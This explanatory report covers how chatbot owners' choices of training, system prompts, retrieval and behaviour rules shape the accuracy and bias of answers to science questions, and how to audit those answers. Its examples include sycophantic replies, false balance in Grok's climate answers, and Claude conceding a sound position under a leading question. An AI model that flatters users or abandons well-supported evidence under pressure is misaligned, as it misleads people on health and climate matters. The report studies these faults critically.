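# How the companies that own chatbots shape the accuracy and bias of answers to scientific questions

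## How an owner's decisions reach a chatbot's answer

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI; its rivals include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People ask these programs scientific questions, such as whether the planet is warming and why, whether butter is bad for the heart, or whether a vaccine is safe. The answers depend on the state of the science and on decisions the chatbot's company made before anyone typed the question. The company chose the text the program learned from, the way it answers, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and the places it searches. Each of these choices can make an answer more or less accurate, and can bias it.

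The question "Do mRNA vaccines alter my genes?" can be used to trace the whole process. The correct answer is short, many wrong answers circulate online, and a few true details are misleading on their own.

### The right answer

An mRNA vaccine does not alter a person's DNA. It carries messenger RNA, the genetic instructions for making one harmless viral protein, inside a tiny droplet of fat. A cell takes up the droplet, removes the fat, and builds the protein in its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP, 2021) explained that the mRNA would first have to cross the membrane around the nucleus to alter the DNA inside. An enzyme would then have to copy the mRNA into DNA, and the copy would have to splice into a chromosome, all while the cell was breaking the mRNA down.

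In June 2026 the biomedical engineer Anna Blakney and colleagues published a review in the medical journal *The Lancet* covering laboratory work, clinical trials and safety monitoring of the vaccines. They concluded that the vaccines do not alter a person's DNA, according to the University of British Columbia's *Billions of doses later* (2026). They also found rare but serious side effects, including myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that is more frequent in younger males.

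Reviews like this one let outsiders look up the *scientific consensus*, the position that most experts hold on the evidence. Anyone who scores chatbots needs to turn that position into a *reference answer*, a fixed text to compare with the chatbot's answer.

### Owner, deployer and user

The *owner* is the company that builds a chatbot and controls its training, instructions and search. A *deployer* is another organisation that runs the owner's model in its own product and adds its own instructions, such as a pharmacy chain that uses OpenAI's model to answer customers' questions in its app. The *user* is the person who types the question. When someone uses ChatGPT itself, OpenAI is the owner and there is no separate deployer.

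When these parties' instructions conflict, the owner's ranking determines which ones the model should follow. Some owners publish *behaviour rules*, a written statement of how their models should answer, and OpenAI includes the ranking in its own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which calls deployers "developers", puts root rules that no message can override at the top. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, then the deployer's, then the user's, and last a set of guidelines that context alone can override. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced that text with a version built on five values, which it presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),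 OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains the models, deployers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

The pharmacy's customer therefore ranks below the pharmacy, and usually cannot see what the pharmacy wrote. The pharmacy may not see everything either, since OpenAI can insert system messages that a deployer may not know exist. Deployers also have more freedom than a customer might guess, because OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults. A change of mood in the conversation should not alter these defaults, but an explicit instruction can, within the limits of the higher rules and OpenAI's usage policies.

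### From the question to the answer

Every chatbot of this kind contains a *language model*, a trained program that produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The *training data* are the text from which it first learns language and facts. During training, the model predicts each next token in that text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. The numbers come to reflect how people write about a subject such as vaccines, rather than facts entered by hand. People have written both that mRNA vaccines don't alter DNA and that they are gene therapy in disguise. Which pattern is stronger depends on how many medical journals and forum threads the owner included and which pages the filters removed.

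The training data also end at a cutoff date, so a model whose data end in January 2026 was not trained on a *Lancet* review published that June. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1.

A model fresh from this training continues text rather than answering questions. Given "Do mRNA vaccines alter my genes?", it might well produce four more questions in the style of a health leaflet. *Fine-tuning*, later training that uses example answers or ratings of answers, turns it into a chatbot. The owner first trains the model on sample conversations. Then, typically, people or other models compare two answers to the same question, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Fine-tuning shapes most of the chatbot's manner, including whether a reply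 opens with a flat "No", how many caveats follow, and whether the last line sends the reader to a doctor. It can also change the content, because raters who like a certain kind of answer also reward the claims that tend to come with it.

Before the user's question, the model receives a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user usually cannot see. Anthropic publishes the core of this text for its own apps, with dated revisions, so outsiders can partly check how it affects a vaccine answer. The prompt for Fable 5.1, as Willison recorded, calls for brief responses with brief disclaimers, and for a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth. A model that follows it will probably give the "No" and one line of reasons, and may leave out the rare side effects. Whether that is a loss depends on what the user wanted to know. Deployers can also add instructions here. The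 pharmacy might tell the chatbot to refer every question about vaccines to a pharmacist, and the customer would then get no answer about genes.

*Retrieval* means searching for documents while answering and giving them to the model to use. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search by itself when a question would benefit from current information. When it uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more narrower queries, and it may send more after reading the results. If the user has switched on memory, it may use saved facts about them when rewriting the question. Different queries bring up different pages. One search on vaccines and genes might return the *Lancet* review, while another might return *Systematic methodological flaws in DNA contamination assessment of mRNA vaccines*, a minority-view paper which argues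 that leftover DNA in the vaccines poses a cancer risk. Under OpenAI's ranking, instructions in a retrieved page have no authority over the model, but the model can still take facts from the page. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open the source.

By now the model has one long string of tokens in front of it: the standing instructions, the question, perhaps some web pages. Some models first write out a stretch of reasoning, which OpenAI keeps hidden except, at times, in summary. Then the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, adds it to the string, and the calculation starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

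P(answer | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × P(t₃ | context, t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose the first token of an answer has a 0.90 probability of being "No" and a 0.06 probability of being "There". If the software samples in proportion to these probabilities, about 90% of users get an answer that opens with "No", and about 6% get something like "There is ongoing discussion about…". Each later token depends on that opening, so two people who ask the same question can come away with different impressions even if the owner has changed nothing.

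| Stage | Who decides | Time to change | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Owner | Months, and a costly new training run | Often the end date, little of the content |
| Fine-tuning | Owner | Days to weeks | The behaviour rules, if public; rarely the example answers or ratings |
| System prompt | Owner, then deployer | Minutes | Part of the text, for a few owners; seldom a deployer's |
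| Retrieval | Owner; a deployer can restrict it | Minutes for a setting, longer for a new search supplier | The cited pages; the ranking only in outline |
| Producing the text | Owner, and a deployer for some settings | Minutes | The answer; at most a summary of hidden reasoning |

Websites also affect retrieval, because a site that blocks OpenAI's crawler is not eligible for ChatGPT's search results. In workplaces and universities, the organisation's own settings help determine who has web search, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, so an employee and a private user can get different answers from the same model. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, but the published text omits instructions relevant to science answers. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1, the chatbot's output described further blocks of instructions, including guidance on web search and citation,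 that do not appear in the published version.

Because the late stages cost less than the early ones, owners use them to correct problems from the early ones. An earlier Claude model had training data old enough that it would deny that Donald Trump was president. Anthropic added a correction to the system prompt and, Willison noted, removed it once a newer model had reliable knowledge up to January 2026. An owner could correct for a missing vaccine review the same way in an afternoon. Owners can also revise a system prompt without releasing a new model, as Anthropic did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in January 2026, three months after the original prompt. A chatbot that passed a test in December may therefore be running on different instructions by February under the same name.

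### Words for judging an answer

*Accuracy* is how closely an answer matches the best evidence, including how uncertain that evidence is. An accurate reply to the running question would be: "No, the vaccine's mRNA does not change your DNA, and your cells break it down soon after using it." A reply that also reports the scientific consensus would add: "Reviews of the trials, laboratory work and safety monitoring agree that these vaccines do not alter DNA."

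*Bias* is error or emphasis that leans consistently in one direction. A chatbot might answer a question with "No, although many people still have concerns about this vaccine." One such answer is harmless. But if the chatbot adds such a remark for every vaccine and never for a blood-pressure pill, it is biased, and only a comparison of many answers will reveal the bias.

*False balance* means presenting a weakly supported view as if it had equal standing with a well-supported one, as in "Health agencies say no, other researchers say yes, and the debate continues." Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* gives another example, from an exchange about climate change in which Grok told a reporter that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water."

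*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answer less accurate. If a user writes that the vaccine obviously rewrites genes, a sycophantic chatbot might reply, "You're right to be worried, there is growing evidence that it does."

*Overgeneralisation* is stating a study's finding more broadly than the study supports. *The mRNA-LNP vaccines*, an article critical of the technology, cites an experiment in which the Pfizer vaccine's mRNA gave rise to DNA copies in a dish of human liver cells that had been altered to divide indefinitely. A chatbot would overgeneralise this finding if it answered, "Studies show that the vaccine turns into DNA in your liver." A result in these cells may not hold in a person's liver, and making a DNA copy does not by itself change a chromosome.

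### Three faults that look alike

"Yes, the mRNA joins the DNA in your cells" is a wrong fact. A reader with a good review to hand can catch it.

The reply "Manufacturers use DNA to make these vaccines, and traces of it remain in the finished product" is true, but its emphasis is misleading. Voices for Vaccines' *You put the DNA in, you get the mRNA out* explains that DNA serves as the template for the mRNA and that manufacturers remove almost all of it afterwards. Yet a person who asked whether the vaccines change their genes and got only this reply would reasonably conclude that they do. Such emphasis has had consequences outside chatbots too, as when Joseph Ladapo, then Florida's surgeon general, based a public warning on the same traces. Scientific American reported that experts at the US Food and Drug Administration called the claims unfounded. Emphasis can also mislead by reassuring.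 A user who asks whether the vaccine has any risks, and reads only that it doesn't change DNA, won't learn about myocarditis.

The remaining fault is a correct answer given with the wrong level of confidence. "Probably not, but nobody really knows" badly understates the evidence. "No, human cells can never copy RNA into DNA" overstates it, because human cells contain enzymes that can do this. The "no" is supported by evidence that such copying does not happen to people's DNA after vaccination, and by laboratory results. For example, *LINE1-Mediated Reverse Transcription and Genomic Integration of SARS-CoV-2 mRNA* reports that no DNA copies were detected in the genome of ordinary cultured cells after coronavirus mRNA was put into them. That experiment also has limits, because it used viral mRNA and a laboratory reagent. "No, and the evidence is strong" expresses about the right level of confidence.

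A checker who marks each sentence of a chatbot's answer true or false will find the wrong fact but pass the sentence about traces of DNA. An owner might fix a wrong fact with better data or a search, but better data will do little for a chatbot that has the facts and hedges them all, if fine-tuning taught it to hedge.

### Steering and side effects

An owner can deliberately bias a chatbot's answers by instructing the model to give a particular viewpoint. Language models are "really quite malleable", as the climate scientist Andrew Dessler put it in Scientific American. OpenAI has publicly promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise is limited to system messages and deliberate bias, and it does not cover products that deployers build with OpenAI's models.

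Other biases are unintended. An instruction to be brief can lead a chatbot to leave a caveat out of an answer about vaccines. Raters who prefer a warm tone can end up rewarding answers that agree with the user. OpenAI concedes in its March 2026 account of the Model Spec that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec's rules, and that a model can give the right output in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in a new situation. OpenAI says it publishes the rules partly so that outsiders can tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

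Both sorts count as effects of design, because the person who asked about genes reads the same sentence either way, and the owner built and can change the stages that produced it. Intent matters a good deal for blame, and sometimes for law, but it is hard to establish from outside. The effect of a design choice can be measured with a *controlled comparison*, in which a researcher changes the system prompt, for example, holds everything else fixed, and repeats the question enough times that chance differences in the first token average out.

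## Writing the rules on evidence, consensus and balance

Before an owner can train a chatbot to answer well, or write it a useful system prompt, it has to decide what a good answer is. That is fairly easy for a question like "Do mRNA vaccines alter my genes?" It is harder when studies conflict or haven't been done, or when the public disputes what scientists agree on. Owners who publish rules for their chatbots' behaviour have put at least part of their decision in writing.

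### What the owners have written down

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec sets different rules for different types of question. On factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. When several views exist, it should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. It should answer directly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", if there is no valid opposing view. It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not try to persuade the user.

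The version that replaced this text in October 2026 lists honesty and transparency as one of its five values. Newsroom America summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz judged the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar", so the 2025 passages probably remain a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The flat Earth example has the same weakness as a guide to science questions.

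In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for "calibrated uncertainty", meaning that Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than the evidence supports, even where that puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice", or to make technically true statements that create a false impression, like the reply about traces of DNA in vaccines. On political and social topics, Claude should be even-handed and use neutral terms, but it should present several perspectives only where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

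| State of the evidence | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A direct answer, without false neutrality | An accurate answer, without deliberate vagueness |
| Mixed | Attention to each significant view by acceptance and evidence | Several perspectives, with confidence matched to the evidence |
| Absent | The model may explain that no evidence supports a theory | Claude admits uncertainty or lack of knowledge |
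| Strong, but politically disputed | The model takes up the topic and emphasises the best-supported position | Claude keeps the facts complete and volunteers no political opinion |

The two companies differ mainly in whom they trust. OpenAI directs its model to "reliable sources", while Anthropic allows Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Such disagreement can correct experts' mistakes, but it does harm if Claude is wrong.

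xAI promotes Grok as a truth-seeking chatbot. Its developers also adjusted Grok to appear more "politically neutral", according to Environmental Health News' *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*. These aims can conflict. If one political camp disputes a well-supported finding, a chatbot that reports the finding accurately will look partisan to that camp.

Google and Meta have published less that is directly about scientific consensus. In its policy guidelines for the Gemini app, Google says the app should avoid giving medical information that conflicts with scientific or medical consensus. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. That aim suits a debate about tax rates much better than the question of whether vaccines cause autism.

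These documents all describe what owners want, and the models fall short of it. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully meet the October 2026 Spec. Deployers can also change some defaults. Anthropic lets them alter Claude's even-handedness on political topics, but forbids using Claude to give users false information that could deceive them.

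### Three policies for one question

An owner has roughly three options for how a chatbot answers a disputed scientific question: state the consensus plainly, present the range of views, or weight the views by the evidence for each. These options can produce very different answers to a question such as "Is climate change an urgent threat?"

A chatbot told to state the consensus might answer, "Yes. Human activity has warmed the planet, the damage has begun, and it grows with further warming. The UN's climate panel concludes that time is running out to secure a liveable future."

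This policy gives the user a short answer that anyone can check against a published assessment. In its 2023 synthesis report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) called climate change a threat to human well-being, with very high confidence. The owner doesn't need its own view of climate science, and the model has little opportunity to invent a controversy. But the "Yes" covers different kinds of claims. Measurement and physics can establish the cause of the warming, while "urgent" also depends on what people want to protect and how soon.

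**Present the range of views.** "Many scientists and governments regard climate change as an emergency. Others accept that the planet is warming but would put economic growth and adaptation first. Some people doubt that humans are the main cause."

The best case for this policy comes from politics. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that accuracy is not enough, because a machine can deceive people using only true facts. For controversial topics, Stray proposes "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. A draft that 60% of each side approves of is better than one with 80% approval on one side and 40% on the other, because its approval is equal.

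That test is sensible for an answer about how fast to cut emissions. But it could penalise a chatbot for correctly stating the cause of the warming, since people who reject that finding may also reject any answer that states it. The owner would first have to decide which parts of a question count as controversial, and couldn't use approval ratings to do so.

Grok's answers came close to this policy in an exchange that Scientific American described. Its first answer was that climate change is "a serious threat with urgent aspects" but that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". That is partly true, because a low-lying island has less time than an inland city. A few days later, Grok's answer rejected both "we're all gonna die" and "it's all a hoax". This framing is a problem because anyone can make a position look moderate by choosing the extremes on either side of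 it, and the position of most climate scientists is not halfway between a hoax and the end of humanity. Many scientists would accept Grok's third answer, which was that the planet would endure while farming, infrastructure, economies and vulnerable species faced the most immediate risks.

**Weight the views by evidence.** "Scientists have established beyond reasonable doubt that human activity is the main cause of the warming, which has already made heatwaves more frequent and intense. Estimates of future economic damage vary widely. Whether you call the warming urgent depends partly on how much weight you give to future generations and to unlikely but very large losses. But delay makes any given temperature limit harder to meet."

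This answer separates the well-supported claims from the weaker ones, and a reader who disagrees about the word "urgent" can still use the rest. It is also the longest of the three, and someone has to decide how much weight each view gets. OpenAI's 2025 wording bases that weight on both acceptance and evidence, which can conflict. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of scientists but 37% of American adults said that genetically modified food was safe to eat. A chatbot that measured acceptance among the public would devote most of its answer to the doubters' view.

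An owner also cannot apply proportional attention literally. If a view has 2% of the evidential support, its share of a 200-word answer is four words. The chatbot must either leave the view out or give it more than its share and describe its standing. Leaving it out is usually fine, but if the user asked about that view, the chatbot should explain it and say that few experts hold it, and why.

Weighing the evidence is the best default of the three. It leads a chatbot to state the consensus plainly when the evidence strongly favors one view, and to present a range of views when there is too little evidence to decide.

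### Questions that mix fact and value

"Should we ban GMOs?" (genetically modified organisms, in this case crops) has no scientific answer, although much of the information a person needs to answer it is scientific. If a chatbot treats the whole question as factual, it may reply that GMOs are safe and so we should not ban them, which assumes that safety is the only reason for a ban. If it treats the whole question as a matter of opinion, it may present the safety of the food as a matter of opinion too.

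A chatbot can avoid both errors by splitting the question, starting with the parts that evidence can settle. One part is whether the food is safe to eat. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that the genetically engineered crops then on sale posed more risk to human health than conventional ones. Another part is whether the crops harm farmland, and here the answer is less reassuring. In the same review, the National Academies called the evolution of herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. The answer also depends on the crop and on how farmers manage it.

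Evidence can't settle other parts of the debate, such as how much control seed companies should have, how cautious a government should be about new technology, and whether shoppers have a right to avoid a product for reasons other than safety. On these questions, the chatbot can present the main positions without ranking them, as both OpenAI and Anthropic ask.

The last step is to show the user which facts bear on which reasons. A useful answer might read: "If you're worried about whether the food is safe to eat, the evidence gives little support for a ban. If you object to patents on seeds, that evidence isn't relevant, but changing patent law might address your objection more directly than a ban."

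A rule that separates facts from value judgements needs careful application, because a question that sounds factual can contain a value judgement. "Safe" means that a risk is low enough to accept, and "urgent" means that waiting would do too much harm. The chatbot can report the size of the risk as a fact and then state its standard for safety, for example by comparing modified crops with conventional ones and saying they are as safe.

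Owners face a similar problem when they test for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gave models pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and checked whether both responses had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. That is reasonable for essays on rival healthcare policies. But if one request asked for evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other for evidence that they don't, it would be a fault for the two responses to look equally strong. Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours includes factual accuracy on any topic, which guards against this, and the company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

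### Can the consensus be trusted?

Rules that tell a chatbot to state the consensus or weigh the evidence both rely heavily on what experts have concluded, and experts have been wrong. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most of them. A chatbot built in 1980 to report the consensus would have given the wrong cause to nearly every patient who asked about their ulcer.

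The usual defence of deferring to the scientific consensus is that a chatbot's owner has no better method. For every Marshall and Warren, many dissenters turn out to be wrong, and a model can't run the experiment that would tell them apart. Deferring to the consensus will produce some errors, but fewer than backing dissenters would. This is a good argument for reporting the majority position, but it doesn't justify reporting every majority position with the same confidence.

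The origin of COVID-19 illustrates the difference. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning suggestions that the virus did not have a natural origin as conspiracy theories. The next month five researchers wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Facebook later removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made, but dropped that policy in May 2021. The same month, 18 scientists argued in *Science* that an accidental laboratory release and a natural spillover both remained viable. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not shared data the group had requested.

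The early verdict may still prove right, but the confidence behind it was unjustified. A chatbot that used the 2020 statements as its reference answer would have called a hypothesis that was still open a conspiracy theory. Answering "nobody knows, it's fifty-fifty" would also have been a mistake, because several later studies traced early cases to the area around a Wuhan market. The affair also shows why an owner should define consensus narrowly. A signed statement published in a journal weeks into an outbreak records its signatories' opinions and can't replace a systematic review of the evidence, which nobody could have written in early 2020.

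A different complaint is that the consensus, or a chatbot's version of it, has a political slant. Just Facts, an American research group that publishes on public policy, tested this in 2026, and its president, James Agresti, reported the results in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance*. Agresti points out that earlier studies had found left-leaning values in chatbots, but that this does not prove the chatbots spread falsehoods. Just Facts therefore wrote 100 multiple-choice factual questions, each meant to draw out a falsehood popular on the left or on the right. It fixed its analysis plan in advance, used new accounts so that the chatbots could not tailor their answers to a known user, and published the questions and answers.

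| Chatbot | Correct where the falsehood came from the right | Correct where it came from the left |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Three of the four chatbots did worse on falsehoods from the left, as the critics expected, but Agresti reports that only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers fit a split of 33 questions about falsehoods from the right and 67 about falsehoods from the left. With only 33 questions in a group, one answer moves the score by three points. The scores also depend on the choice of questions, and a group with different politics would pick different falsehoods. Many of the examples concern public spending and poverty, so the scores are weak evidence of how chatbots handle climate or nutrition.

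In one scientific example, Just Facts asked whether the total death rate in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. Its reference answer is "About the same". Claude answered "Vaccine" but noted that the finding was not statistically significant and that "overwhelming real-world evidence" had later reversed it. Agresti counts the answer as a falsehood from the right and the claim of a reversal as one from the left.

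The trial data support Just Facts on the main point. In the US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 review of the Pfizer trial, 21 people died in the vaccine group and 17 in the placebo group, out of roughly 22,000 in each. The ratio is 21/17, or about 1.24. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval of such a ratio is

1.24 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/21 + 1/17)) ≈ 0.65 to 2.3

The data are therefore compatible with a vaccine that cut deaths from all causes by a third, and with one that more than doubled them. "About the same" describes the counts correctly, but they don't show that the vaccine saves no lives, because the trial was far too small to detect a realistic effect on total deaths. It was large enough to show an effect on illness. Its first main analysis found 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group.

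Claude's note was poorly worded, since later evidence can't reverse a difference that the trial never established. But Agresti's objection to the later evidence goes too far. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in health and habits, which can distort comparisons outside a trial. Researchers have to adjust for these differences and may not fully succeed. That is a reason to be less confident in those studies, but it doesn't make their conclusions false.

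When Agresti pressed the point, Claude's output included a concession that "deferring to institutional consensus" had led it to misrepresent the evidence. The concession was no more careful than the note. It also shows a risk that, under Anthropic's rule on disagreeing with official bodies, a leading question can make the model drop a sound position as well as an unsound one.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

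The best reply to critics of consensus is for the chatbot to report the strength of the evidence along with its verdict. On the trial question it could answer: "Deaths were about the same, and too few for the trials to show whether the vaccines raised or lowered the overall death rate. The trials did show a large reduction in illness. Evidence on deaths comes mainly from later studies, which are bigger but more prone to bias." Sceptics and supporters of the vaccines could both check each sentence.

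Scientists already have systems for rating evidence, so an owner need not invent one. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence. In medicine, many reviewers use GRADE. They usually start evidence from randomised trials at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". They then lower the rating for faults such as a risk of bias, conflicting results or too few events, and can raise it for strengths such as a very large effect. The evidence on deaths in the vaccine trials would be rated lower because there were too few deaths, regardless of the reviewers' views on vaccines.

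These ratings also help where evidence is absent. "Studies have found no harm" can mean that researchers looked carefully in large studies and found none, or that nobody has looked. A rule could require the chatbot to tell the user which. For example, if no one has tested a dietary supplement in pregnant women, the chatbot should say "Nobody has tested this in pregnancy, so its safety is unknown" rather than "There is no evidence of harm".

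Ratings can also mislead, because reviewers can share the blind spots of their field and a model can attach "high confidence" to a claim that no reviewer rated. An owner can reduce both risks by requiring the chatbot to name and date the assessment behind a rating. A user who read in 2021 that the laboratory hypothesis was implausible "according to a March 2020 paper by five researchers" would at least have known how old the judgment was and that it came from a single paper.

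## Measuring accuracy and bias

Once a company has decided what a good answer is, it can check how often its chatbot gives one. Outsiders can check too, and anyone choosing a chatbot for a clinic or a school probably should. The usual method is an audit, in which someone asks the chatbot a fixed list of questions, scores its answers against reference answers, and reports the result with its margin of error. The auditor makes a choice at every step, and some of those choices change the score more than switching to another company's chatbot would.

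Two studies published in 2026 cover most of the steps. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, and University College London (UCL) tested up to 33 language models on climate questions and presented the results in November at the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Tiller and colleagues (2026) audited five chatbots on health questions in February 2025 and published the results in the journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026, as *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. All five companies have released newer models since the audit, so its scores are out of date, but its design is still worth studying.

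### Choosing the questions

An accuracy score applies only to the kinds of questions tested. To measure how often ordinary users get a bad answer, an auditor should use questions that resemble what people really ask, in roughly the same proportions. The questions should be harder than those if the aim is to find weak points before the public does.

Tiller and colleagues wrote ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). They modelled the questions on common searches and familiar myths, and worded them to push chatbots towards misinformation in order to find weak points. They put the 50 questions to Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. Experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly"). BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines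 a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead lay users to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

The title of CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* overgeneralises this finding, although the article includes the researchers' warning that hostile questions may have inflated the figure. Such questions can show where chatbots fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

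The topic made a large difference. Tiller and colleagues reported each topic's result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the result and what chance would produce. A negative score means fewer problems than expected. Vaccines scored −2.57 and cancer −2.12, while athletic performance scored +3.74 and nutrition +4.35. An owner that tested its chatbot only on vaccines would get a flattering result and learn nothing about its advice on nutrition or athletic performance.

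Accuracy also depends on the kind of task. In the UNESCO–UCL study, the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. When the researchers supplied a piece of evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted a scientific claim, the best models were correct only 71% to 77% of the time.

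The study also included 656 questions about climate policy. The best models scored 94.5% on questions about the effect of a single measure, such as a coal tax, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). Other questions asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. A coal tax and a wind power subsidy, for example, can achieve less than that sum if each would have closed the same coal plant. The models averaged 33.8% on these questions, about what guessing would produce. The published figures exaggerate the drop somewhat, because they give the best models' scores for the easier tasks and an average for the hardest. Even so, a chatbot that explains the greenhouse effect well may be no help to someone drafting a climate plan.

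### Fixing the reference answers

An auditor should write the reference answers before seeing the chatbot's answers, because a fluent reply makes it tempting to adjust the standard. For textbook questions, a published assessment such as an IPCC report will usually supply the answer. A checklist works well for open questions, which need a more flexible standard. For "Do mRNA vaccines alter my genes?" the checklist might require the reply to say no, give a correct reason, convey that the evidence is strong, and avoid implying that leftover traces of DNA change anyone's genes.

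*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* describes a test in which researchers wrote 60 questions that patients with nerve pain from diabetes might ask. For each question, they listed six elements from clinical guidelines, and they scored an answer's agreement with the guidelines as the percentage of those elements it contained.

Some questions have no published answer to check a chatbot against. Kitson (2026) explained in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that, for climate policies, the UNESCO–UCL team used En-ROADS, a simulator that estimates how policy and technology choices affect emissions, energy systems and future warming. A simulator gives a definite answer to every question, which makes scoring easy. But its answers depend on its builders' assumptions, so a chatbot that disagrees with it is not necessarily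 wrong.

Human experts also make mistakes in reference answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 of the final answers right. Graders had at first marked several of those 49 wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

An auditor should recheck the reference answer whenever a strong model disagrees with it. But if the auditor rechecks only the disagreements, the model's score can only rise, because each correction changes a mark from wrong to right. The auditor should also recheck a random sample of the answers that matched, in case the model and the reference share a mistake.

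### Allowing for lucky guesses

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 hypotheses from published business research and asked whether the studies had supported each one. The chatbot was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025, when they used a newer model. These raw scores are less impressive than they look, because random guessing would get about half the answers right.

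The standard correction subtracts the score that guessing would earn and divides by the room left above it:

corrected score = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

For the 2025 result, this gives (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60, meaning ChatGPT was 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The same formula gives 53% for the 2024 result.

Even 60% is too high, because the list had more true hypotheses than false ones. Cicek and colleagues found that ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the false hypotheses, so it called the other 83.6% true. If that figure and the 80% describe the same round, false hypotheses made up at most 0.20/0.836, or 24%, of the list, because a larger share would have produced more errors than ChatGPT made. A program that always answered "true" would then have scored at least 76%.

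One remedy is to average the scores on true and false statements, so that each group counts equally. Even if ChatGPT had got every true hypothesis right, its average would have been (1.00 + 0.164)/2 = 58%, or 16% after correcting for chance. An auditor can also avoid the problem by using equal numbers of true and false statements, or by reporting the two scores separately. This matters particularly for scientific questions, because a chatbot that tends to say yes will do well on any list made up mostly of established facts.

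The correction also makes tasks with different numbers of options comparable:

| Task | Raw score | Score from guessing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicek's hypotheses, 2025, on a 50% baseline | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| UNESCO–UCL: does this evidence support the claim? (if there were two options) | 71–77% | 50% | 42–54% |
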